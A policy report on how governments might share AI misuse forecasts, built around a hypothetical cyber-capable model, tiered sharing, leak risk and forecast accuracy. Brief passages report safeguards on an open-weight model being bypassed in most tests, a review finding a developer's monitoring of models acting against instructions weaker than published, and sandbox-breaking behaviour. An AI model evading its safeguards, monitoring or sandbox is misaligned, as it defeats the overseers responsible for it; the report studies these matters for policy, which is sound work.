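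The incentive to steal a model fades faster for some tasks than for others. The Straits Times reported that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 turned software flaws into working attacks in 12% of attempts, nearly as often as Mythos at 14%. But in longer simulated attacks run by the security firm Irregular, it completed only three of 13 scenarios, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. A gang that wanted N4 for a long, multi-step intrusion might still have reason to steal it after an open-weight model had matched it on simpler work. AISI also cautioned that its results cover only cyber abilities, so the lag may differ for biological misuse. Each new frontier model also renews the incentive until open-weight models catch up.

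An estimate can still be dangerous when the incentive to steal is gone. With a free model the chance of access is close to 100%, and the gang would find an attack worth trying even at its original belief of 10%. The estimate no longer affects whether the gang gets a capable model, but the gang may still learn from it what to do with the model. Safeguards are unlikely to help much. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The judgement that N4 helps most between the office network and the pumps would stay sensitive until the utilities had secured that route.

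### Defenders need the same details

The best argument against withholding is that a general warning, like the one from the Five Eyes agencies, leaves a water company unsure what to fix first.

Shevlane and Dafoe set out conditions that determine whether disclosing research helps attackers or defenders more. Disclosure helps attackers less if they would have got the knowledge anyway, or if they lack the skill and resources to apply it. It helps defenders more if they did not already know of the problem, if it brings more people to work on a solution, and if there is an effective solution that is cheap and quick to spread.

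Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Attackers are likely to find a flaw on their own, programmers can often fix it within weeks, and an automatic update delivers the fix to everyone. Locks that share a master key do not meet the conditions. When a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse was often more like the locks, because it exploits habits that people cannot easily change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would.

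Even the favourable case now looks weaker than it did in 2020. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model used the fixes to locate the flaws and produced working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Disclosing a flaw can still favour defence, but defenders have less time to act on it.

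The N4 estimate falls between the software flaw and the locks, because some utilities could disconnect a vulnerable system in an afternoon while others would need seven months to replace their remote login equipment. Whether attackers would already know what the estimate contains depends partly on what the developer has disclosed. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and described what it could do, so a leaked government estimate that repeated this would have added little. If Norrland has not disclosed what N4 can do, attackers would learn much more from a leaked estimate.

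Withholding can also leave a mistake uncorrected. In 2013, researchers who believed they had discovered a new type of botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because no existing antitoxin seemed to work against it. This limited the number of laboratories that could look for a treatment. When other laboratories finally received samples, their results contradicted the original findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues took this as a sign that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess. An inflated misuse estimate could likewise go uncorrected for years if only one ministry has read it.

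The attacker's calculation can be used to estimate roughly how much harm the defenders' gain would have to outweigh. Suppose twenty gangs like the one above would read a published estimate and try to get into N4. If each has a 5% chance, one gets in on average. If there is a 60% chance that N4 gives that gang four extra successes, publication causes 2.4 extra successful attacks in expectation. Sharing the estimate with ten governments, with an 18% chance of a leak, causes about 0.4. On these figures, sharing is worthwhile if it prevents one successful attack, while publication would have to prevent three.

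Those ten governments still have to get the warning to whoever can act on it. For software, that may be a small group. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview before any comparable open-weight model existed, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Warning water utilities is harder, because each one has to change its own equipment. Sending the full N4 estimate to 200 utilities would be almost the same as publishing it, because if each had a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 98%.

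## The case for sharing by level of detail and recipient

A government can write several versions of a finding, with more or less detail, and choose who receives each, rather than publishing the finding or keeping it within one ministry. Supporters of this approach, known as *tiered sharing*, accept that other governments need warnings and that a detailed misuse estimate can be an attention hazard, but they disagree about how to sort the information. The approach also depends on recipients keeping the information secret and companies continuing to supply it, and a government can't be sure of either.

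### Two questions about each document

Thurnherr's proposed framework for the British and American institutes begins with information that would be worth sharing with the Network if there were no risk. The institute then asks whether the information includes anything proprietary, meaning something a company wants to keep from its competitors, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or endanger national security. Each answer can be no, unclear or yes.

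| | A leak would do no such harm | Unclear | A leak could do such harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not proprietary** | share | decide case by case | hold back |
| **Unclear** | decide case by case | decide case by case | hold back |
| **Proprietary** | hold back | hold back | hold back |

Thurnherr called the information in the "share" cell "No Brainers". It includes lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluations and risk management, definitions of an AI incident, and testing software such as AISI's Inspect.

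Answering yes to any one of the questions puts information in the "High Trust" tier. This tier includes model weights, access to unreleased models, the results of tests on those models, and detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies. Thurnherr would not share these with the Network for now, though an institute might still share them with a close ally.

The "Gray Area" covers the remaining cases, in which at least one answer is unclear and neither is yes. Thurnherr put risk estimates and capability forecasts in this category, along with early research results, detailed test methods and test results for models already on the market. An institute would have to weigh the benefits of sharing them against the incentive that a leaked misuse estimate could give an attacker.

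This placement is probably best read as an average over quite different documents. If AISI extends a trend from its own published tests, the answer to both questions is no, and it can share the result. Norrland's forecast that N4 will be ready by October is proprietary because it reveals the company's plans, even if a criminal could do little with it. The ministry's estimate that a gang using N4 would succeed against one in ten utilities fails the leak question, no matter who wrote it. Thurnherr recognised the problem and suggested that future work split the categories more finely so that fewer answers are "unclear".

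The framework is also strictest when a warning would be most useful. Test results for an unreleased model are High Trust until its release and Gray Area afterwards. A forecast that draws on tests of an unfinished N4 would presumably fall under the same rule, so most of the Network would have to wait until October to see it. The water utility that needs seven months to replace its remote-login equipment would then finish in May, no earlier than it would have without the forecast. An institute can avoid this only by removing the information that came from the tests or by making an exception.

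### Sorting by audience, danger, use and time

Canada's institute bases what to share on who will receive it. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* distinguishes between the public, trusted actors such as governments, and the model's developer. The public should get enough to understand a result but nothing that would help someone misuse the model. Trusted actors can receive more under suitable controls. The developer may need everything, including the weaknesses testers found, because it has to fix them.

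The Canadian proposal names the Network's members among the institutions that could securely receive documented methods for getting past a model's safeguards. Thurnherr left detailed test methods to case-by-case decisions, partly because a leak could help someone draw dangerous abilities out of a model. The two proposals agree on the kind of harm, but the Canadian one seems to assume that ten governments are better able to keep a secret than Thurnherr did, and neither proposal measures that ability.

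*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) sorts information by how close a model is to a dangerous ability. It divides the path to a "red line", an unacceptable ability, into zones marked by earlier and weaker abilities. For N4, the first zone might be marked by finding known flaws in a utility's software, and the next by combining several flaws on a test network. The red line might be breaking into a defended network unaided. Developers would report each step to an AI institute as soon as internal tests revealed it. The institutes would tell one another and protect the information more strictly as the model approached the red line, classifying it if necessary.

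This gives governments several warnings instead of one, and the early ones are the least dangerous to share. However, Pistillo and Stix propose that institutes rely on existing arrangements for exchanging classified information. A country that has no such arrangement with Britain or the United States could receive the early warnings but not the later ones, when the danger is urgent.

Companies have a scheme of their own. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes:

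- weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards
- threats, such as groups that try to gain unauthorised access
- "capabilities of concern", which could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping with biological weapons or cyber attacks

These are subjects rather than levels of sensitivity, and the N4 estimate would probably fit the third. The agreement protects sensitive information by limiting how members use it. They may apply what they learn to their safeguards, evaluations or incident plans, for instance, but only to make AI safer and more secure. Governments could do the same. Britain might give an ally the N4 estimate on condition that the ally uses it to protect utilities and does not pass it to its AI companies or military hackers. But Britain would find it very hard to check whether an ally's intelligence service kept that promise.

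The Forum reported that the first year of sharing led to concrete security improvements at member companies. It was still exploring how to share with governments. It warned that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or lost business, and advised against rules under which a voluntary warning automatically triggers a legal duty to report.

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) propose in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* that different people receive the same information at different times. They borrowed the idea from software security, where someone who finds a flaw usually tells the manufacturer before the public. A coordinator within the US government would collect reports of dangerous AI capabilities from developers and researchers and pass the important ones to "defenders", such as the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure. This would give the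 defenders as long as possible to act before the public found out.

Their design is for one country. An international version would need a coordinator that many governments trusted and a clearer idea of what to report. Many of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed said existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. With a vague definition, cautious companies may flood the coordinator with trivial reports while others report nothing.

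### One forecast in three versions

To see what recipients gain and lose, take the January forecast about N4 and write it for three audiences.

| Version | Recipients | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Public | anyone | By the end of this year, it is more likely than not that an AI model will be able to break into an ordinary utility's control network without human help. |
| Partner | all Network governments | There is at least a 60% chance that an AI model will be able to do this to a typical water utility by October. The likeliest route runs from the office network to the pumps. Utilities should separate the two and replace old remote-login equipment. |
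| Full | one or two close allies | The model is Norrland's N4. A moderately skilled ransomware gang would succeed against one in ten utilities with it and one in fifty without it. The estimate rests on tests of an unfinished version and on Norrland's training plan. |

A water company's security manager can use the public version to ask for a larger budget, but it doesn't help the manager decide whether to spend the money on remote-login equipment, staff training or backup pumps. A gang would learn little from the public version beyond what is in the NCSC's published forecasts.

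With the partner version, a regulator abroad can choose a measure and set a deadline. It can then order its 200 utilities to replace the equipment by September without forwarding the forecast or mentioning AI. An attacker would learn much less from the order than from the forecast. However, a utility engineer who doesn't know the reason for the order can't suggest a cheaper way to meet it.

A close ally with the full version can check the reasoning. Its own institute might have evidence that the tests of the unfinished N4 were too easy, or that Norrland's safeguards would stop most gangs. The ally could also press Norrland to guard the weights more carefully before October. Most water regulators could do none of this, which is a good reason to leave the model's name and the success rates out of the partner version.

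A version that leaves out the model's name may still identify it. If Norrland has told its customers to expect N4 in October and no other developer plans a release that month, anyone who reads "by October" in a leaked partner version can work out which model it means. The Canadian institute advises evaluators to analyse, before sharing, what a reader could infer.

The ministry could write "in the second half of the year" instead. A utility that starts in January and works at the normal pace finishes in August, in time for October but not for July. If it knew the month was October, it could keep to that pace, but with the vaguer date it would have to decide whether to pay extra for faster work that may prove unnecessary. Protecting a model's name through tiering can therefore leave defenders worse off, even when the name itself is of no use to them.

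The problem largely disappears once a company has announced its model. In April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, the UK government told business leaders in an open letter that AISI had found the model substantially more capable at cyber offence than any it had previously assessed. The letter also said AISI now estimated that the cyber abilities of frontier models were doubling every four months rather than every eight. AISI published its evaluation too. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

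The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI released those findings six days after the announcement and was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing. The public version was unusually detailed and quick, but it was an evaluation of a finished model, and a foreign water regulator would have needed the forecast months earlier.

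### More recipients, more leaks

The chance of a leak grows with the number of recipients and with time. If each member of the Network has an independent 3% chance of leaking a document in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 6% if two members have it and about 26% if all ten do. If all ten keep the document for three years, the chance rises to about 60%.

Tiering reduces the expected damage from leaks by giving the most harmful details to fewer members. Suppose a leak of the full N4 estimate would cause 100 million in damage and a leak of the partner version 10 million. If all ten members hold the full version for a year, the expected damage is about 26 million. If only two hold it and the other eight hold the partner version, the expected damage is about 8 million, with 6 million from the two and 2 million from the eight.

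Giving the full version to the other eight would add about 18 million in expected damage, or a little over 2 million per recipient. Sharing it would be worthwhile only if each recipient could use the extra details to prevent more harm than that. A country with a strong institute of its own might be able to, but not one that would only tell its utilities to replace the same equipment.

The 3% is invented, and real members will differ. If eight members each have a 1% chance of leaking and two each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one leak is still about 25%. Leaving out the two weakest members reduces it to about 8%, whereas leaving out two of the others reduces it only to about 24%. So who receives a document matters more than how many do. But the members with the weakest security may also be the least able to make their own forecasts, and helping them improve their security could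 be better than excluding them.

Leaks may not be independent either. If all ten governments read the estimate on one shared system, a single break-in gives it to the attacker as surely as ten would, although the system's owner can concentrate on defending it.

Security specialists face a similar problem when a company lets outsiders test an unreleased model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to match kinds of access with kinds of risk, such as theft of the model, stolen passwords, accidental exposure and access that continues after the work has ended. They recommend giving each tester only the access the test requires, for a limited time, and assuming that someone will eventually break in.

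The time limit is easy to apply to forecasts. If ten members delete the N4 estimate after six months, the chance of a leak is about 14%, compared with 60% if they keep it for three years. The estimate becomes less useful to defenders as open-weight models catch up and utilities replace their equipment, so they lose little by deleting it. The sender would have to trust the members to delete every copy.

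### Control over who sees it next

The calculation assumes that recipients don't forward the document. Intelligence services try to ensure this with *originator control*, a rule that lets whoever produced the information decide who else may see it. American agencies mark such documents ORCON. If the United States gives Britain the full N4 estimate under this rule, British officials can read and act on it, but they need American permission to show it to Canada or quote it in a warning to utilities.

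Without such a rule, the number of holders can grow quickly. If each of the ten members forwards the estimate to three other organisations, forty will hold it. If each has the same 3% chance of leaking it within a year, the chance of a leak in that year rises from 26% to about 70%. Originator control doesn't protect against spies or hackers, but it gives a government some reason to share, because the government knows roughly where the document has gone.

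Permission can take time, and the originator may refuse. A British regulator who has read that N4 can get from an office network to the pumps might wait weeks for permission to tell a water company. Agencies can partly avoid this problem by ending the document with a less sensitive version that the recipient may pass on without asking, a practice often called a tear line. For N4, the full version would come with the partner version and an instruction for utilities attached.

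Originator control becomes more complicated when the information comes from a company. Norrland gives its forecast to the American government, which shares it with Britain, and Britain wants to warn Kenya. Britain needs American consent, and the United States may have promised Norrland confidentiality. Any of the three can stop the warning, including Norrland, which has the most to lose commercially.

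### What nuclear inspectors do with secrets

International bodies have handled secret intelligence before. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) studied governments that know of another state's violation but hesitate to report it, because doing so could reveal the satellite, informant or intercepted call that alerted them. They argued that an international organisation can solve this problem if it can analyse and act on the intelligence while keeping it from most of its own members.

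They tested this on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, using new data on what governments had disclosed to it and the full set of known proliferation cases. After the agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, governments shared more with it, and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The evidence is observational, and the agency also gained wider inspection powers in the years after the 1991 Gulf War, so the effect of secrecy is hard to separate from that of better inspections.

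Their later book, *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), extends the argument to trade, war crimes and foreign investment. In the economic cases, companies and governments hold back commercially sensitive information, and an organisation with good confidentiality rules can get them to share more of it. AI forecasts look more like the economic cases than the nuclear ones, since much of the information a government would have to protect concerns companies' plans rather than spies' identities.

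On this evidence, members might send the Network more forecasts if it had a small secure office to receive them. The office could compare the full estimates and send every member a summary. There is no public evidence that the Network has such an office.

But the nuclear comparison has a limit. When a government tips off the IAEA about a hidden facility, inspectors can ask to visit the site. An office that received a forecast about N4 could check it only if Norrland let the office's staff test the unfinished model. Otherwise the office would pass on an unverified judgement. Carnegie and Carson also warned that confidential systems give the best-informed states subtle influence, because those states choose which secrets to share. The United States could, for example, report its fears about Chinese models but not about American ones.

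### Whether companies keep cooperating

An institute depends on the companies that build unreleased models for most of what it knows about them. Thurnherr warned that a company that thinks an institute has shared too much may stop volunteering information. If the law doesn't oblige the company to provide it, or officials don't know what to ask for, the institute loses its advantage and will soon have little left to share with anyone.

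AISI did lose access to an important model in September 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September, and the Financial Times reported that the company had declined to let AISI test it beforehand, although it had given similar American organisations access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations. Anthropic gave no public explanation. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies, and that some worried Washington would become the only place where frontier AI was reviewed.

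The British government was milder in public. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI still worked closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic, and that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only a week earlier. The spokesperson added that the risks crossed borders and no country could tackle them alone.

TNW collected sharply different reactions to the decision. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought it was only the beginning, and that no serious British strategy could rely on AISI for more than two years. McBride reasoned that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded that testing should be compulsory, because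 an institute that relies on voluntary participation "has no teeth".

TNW suggested that the next launch would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception. By that standard it was, since AISI was among the organisations that tested Anthropic's next Mythos model, 5.2, before its release in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But between the two launches the White House asked companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them, then reversed the request by October, The Straits Times reported. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

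The episode gives only weak support to Thurnherr's warning, since no report said that AISI had shared too much or that Anthropic was worried about the Network. The episode does support a broader worry, that an institute can lose access however well it keeps secrets. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that the American government had ordered Anthropic that June to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States. Anthropic responded by suspending access for all customers. A British law that made testing compulsory could not override an order like that.

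Forecasts are somewhat less exposed to this than evaluation results, because AISI needs no one's permission to extend a trend from models already on the market. But it would lose the early tests that show whether the next model is above the trend, and those tests would make its forecast better than an outsider's.

To keep a company's trust, an institute could let the company read and edit any version sent to partners. Anthropic has made such an arrangement with outside reviewers, and the results show how much readers of the shorter, edited version can miss.

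### When the shorter version misleads

In October 2026 three researchers at the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's account of the risk that its models would act against their instructions in important settings (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked from the company's internal report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither, so in this case outsiders at least learned that the full report gave a different impression.

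A second METR project was redacted far more heavily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drove the acceleration could give others a roadmap and increase the risks that concerned METR.

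That is the usual argument for tiers. It may well be right about the technical evidence, but it applies less clearly to the estimate itself. In its public report in August, Anthropic said its research had "not yet" sped up by a factor of two. As the consultant Brinsa (2026) pointed out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a separate assessment of the private report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

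The public wording was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the factor was well below two. A government could mislead its partners in the same way with a partner version of the N4 estimate. "The chance of a successful attack is below 20%" is true whether the ministry's figure is 2% or 19%. A country whose manual controls are worth their cost only when the chance is above 10% would need to know which. The percentage alone would hardly help a gang that did not know the model or the method, so a ministry that gives its partners only an upper limit harms them and gains very little security.

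Some omissions are necessary, so partners need a way to find out whether the missing material would change their minds. For example, METR's agreement with Anthropic for the research-acceleration work let METR say whether the company had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Governments could use a trusted reader to make similar disclosures. If Britain sent the full N4 estimate to Canada and the partner version to the rest of the Network, a Canadian official could compare them and tell the others whether the partner version supported the same decisions. The others would then have more than Britain's word to rely on, though they still would not know the model's name.

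## Are the forecasts accurate enough to share?

A trusted reader can confirm that a shortened estimate supports the same decisions as the full one, but both versions mislead if the estimate is wrong. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) that governments should not base policy on anyone's probability that AI will cause human extinction. Their reasons apply to only some of the documents governments might share.

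### Where a probability comes from

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways, and two of them don't work for extinction by AI. The first is to argue from past cases, as a car insurer does when it sets a premium from the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI closely enough. The second is to reason from a dependable theory. Astronomers can estimate how often a catastrophic asteroid impact occurs because they have observed thousands of small ones and know how frequency falls with size. There is no comparable theory for AI, because the outcome depends on technical progress and on how governments respond to it.

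That leaves personal judgement, which the essay calls "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median *superforecaster*, a generalist with an unusually good forecasting record, put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Few participants changed their minds during months of debate, although the organisers paid people for persuading others.

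The essay also argues, on political grounds, that a government owes people a justification when it restricts what they may do, for example by limiting the release of open-weight models, and that a number alone doesn't provide one.

But Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones, such as benchmark results and economic effects. A forecaster who predicted the timing of earlier milestones well will probably do so for later ones. By this standard, Norrland's 60% chance for October is reasonable to share. The ministry's 2% chance of a large water outage is harder to judge. Criminals have attacked utilities before, so analysts have some precedents, but none of those criminals had N4. Estimates of the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic have much the same weaknesses as the extinction estimates.

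### Scoring a forecast

The *Brier score*, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If N4 can break into a typical utility by October, Norrland's 60% forecast scores (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16. If it can't, the forecast scores 0.6², or 0.36. One score means little, since a good forecaster's 60% predictions should fail four times in ten.

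Averages over many forecasts are more informative than the score of a single forecast. Suppose two ministries forecast the same ten capabilities, and five arrive on time. One ministry gives every capability a 50% chance, so its average squared error is 0.25. The other gives 80% to five capabilities, four of which arrive, and 20% to the other five, one of which arrives. Its average squared error is lower, at (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/10, or 0.16, so other governments would have good reason to prefer its warnings.

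Scoring is a poor test of forecasts of rare harms. Suppose the true annual chance of a large water outage is 0.2%, and the ministry says 2%. In each year without an outage, the ministry's Brier score is 0.0004, which is almost perfect. Ten such years in a row would have an 82% chance of happening if the ministry is right and a 98% chance if its estimate is ten times too high, so a decade without an outage would be only weak evidence of the error. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined two forecasters who both know the true probabilities, except that one never forecasts below 1%. They calculated that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for Brier scores to show reliably which forecaster was better.

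Officials can partly avoid this problem by forecasting the steps that lead to a harm. Within a year they could check whether N4 can get from an office network to the pumps, how many gangs tried something similar and how many utilities had replaced their equipment. They would still have to judge how the steps combine, and the biology forecasts show how wrong that judgment can be.

### Biology forecasts that missed in both directions

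In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. When the institute asked the experts to suppose that an AI model matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, their median estimate rose to 1.5%.

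Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025, more than five years earlier than they expected and only months after they made their forecasts.

A government that received the study would then have had an apparent reason to raise its risk estimate fivefold. But the test measured what a model knows, and a would-be attacker also has to do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial to measure how much the knowledge helps. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble parts of the process of building a virus. Everyone could search the internet,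 and about half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with the usual safety filters turned off.

Four of the 77 participants with AI finished the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how much AI would improve wet lab skills, before the results were known. The forecasters expected AI to make much more difference than it did.

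| Forecast of how many would finish the core tasks | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the worst predictions despite knowing the most about the work, though there were only 17 of them. A government that asks its best scientists for a misuse estimate should probably ask experienced forecasters too.

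Forecasters expected a model to pass the virology test much later than one did, and a different group expected AI to help novices much more than it did. An estimate of misuse risk needs both judgements. The errors may partly cancel, but a government can't count on that.

The estimated jump to 1.5% hasn't appeared in later forecasts either. Parry and colleagues questioned 77 people, whose median estimate of the risk for 2028 was 0.3%, even though o3 had passed the virology test months earlier and the survey defined an outbreak more broadly. The comparison is loose because the two groups were different. When 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the trial's results, their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

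The trial does not rule out that AI helps. So few people finished that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They warned against using this as a worst-case estimate, because the models and people's skill in using them would improve.

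Results from work done on a computer were very different. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study of such tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The AI Security Institute's finding that AI greatly improved the odds of writing a workable protocol also came from written work. An estimate based on tests like these would have exaggerated what a novice could do in a laboratory in 2025, but one based only on the trial might understate what a trained biologist could do with the models of late 2026.

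### How Britain's cyber forecasts have done

The NCSC has been publishing forecasts of AI's effect on cyber attacks for nearly three years, long enough to compare some of them with what has happened.

| Judgement | Published | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | January 2024 | Serious incidents rose, then fell; AI's part is unknown |
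| Attackers will highly likely improve existing methods rather than create new ones | May 2025 | Matches the attacks reported in November 2026 |
| AI will almost certainly increase attacks on systems that lack security fixes | May 2025 | Not the pattern in the November report |
| Fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely to 2027 | May 2025 | Autonomous tools carry out simple attacks |

In November 2026 the agency reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, attackers were combining tools for testing a company's defences with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. They broke into some systems and knocked some services offline. The attacks exploited old weaknesses but were faster, more persistent and cheaper than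 before. This is close to the NCSC's prediction in May 2025 that most groups would almost certainly rely on commercial and open-source models.

The agency was less successful at predicting which weaknesses attackers would use. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* relays that the attackers were guessing weak passwords and looking for systems exposed to the internet, rather than exploiting known flaws that owners had failed to fix. A company that had spent its whole budget on faster security updates would have prepared for the wrong attacks. However, the May 2025 assessment also recommended basic precautions, and attacks on unfixed flaws may still increase.

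The number of incidents can't settle whether the January 2024 forecast was right, because the forecast was about AI's effect on attacks and the totals don't show how many there would have been without AI. The agency handled 89 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2024 and 204 in the following year, according to HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says*. It counted 80 in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Yet in April 2026 the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had called the number "fairly steady", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances*. At the previous year's rate, there would have been about 120 attacks by the end of March, more than the agency counted in the full year, so either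 Horne was speaking loosely or the agency had changed how it counts.

The forecast's wording also makes it hard to score, because "to 2027" could mean the start of the year or the end, and people can disagree about what makes an attack advanced. A forecast of 30%, the middle of the range for "unlikely", would score 0.49 if someone had carried out a fully automated advanced attack by the deadline and 0.09 if nobody had. Nobody can tell which score applies until the agency says what would count.

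Some judgements also went out of date quickly. In January 2024 the NCSC forecast how much AI would help attackers with "lateral movement" over the next two years. Lateral movement means getting from one part of a network to another, as the gang in the N4 example would do to get from the office to the pumps. The NCSC expected AI to give minimal help to states and organised criminals, and none to novices. In April 2026, three months after the two years ended, Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a network. The forecast may well have been right for its period, but a regulator still using it that spring would have been badly misled.

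The agency's latest assessment, NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, covers the period to 2028. According to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, the agency thinks that by then someone will likely have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure in Britain. This forecast has a specific event and a date, so it could be scored if the agency defines "AI-powered" and discloses the attack. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* quoted Horne's warning that month of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents "in the coming months". That warning would be much harder to score.

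### Is it 2027 or 2050?

Forecasts of broader AI milestones differ by decades. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, concluded in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gave median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

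The dates differ partly because the definitions do. The AI Futures Project's date is for a single occupation. The institute's panels estimated when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so slow progress in one occupation could delay the milestone. The panels were also told to assume that AI would reach the milestone this century, and they answered in April and May, about six months before the AI Futures Project's update.

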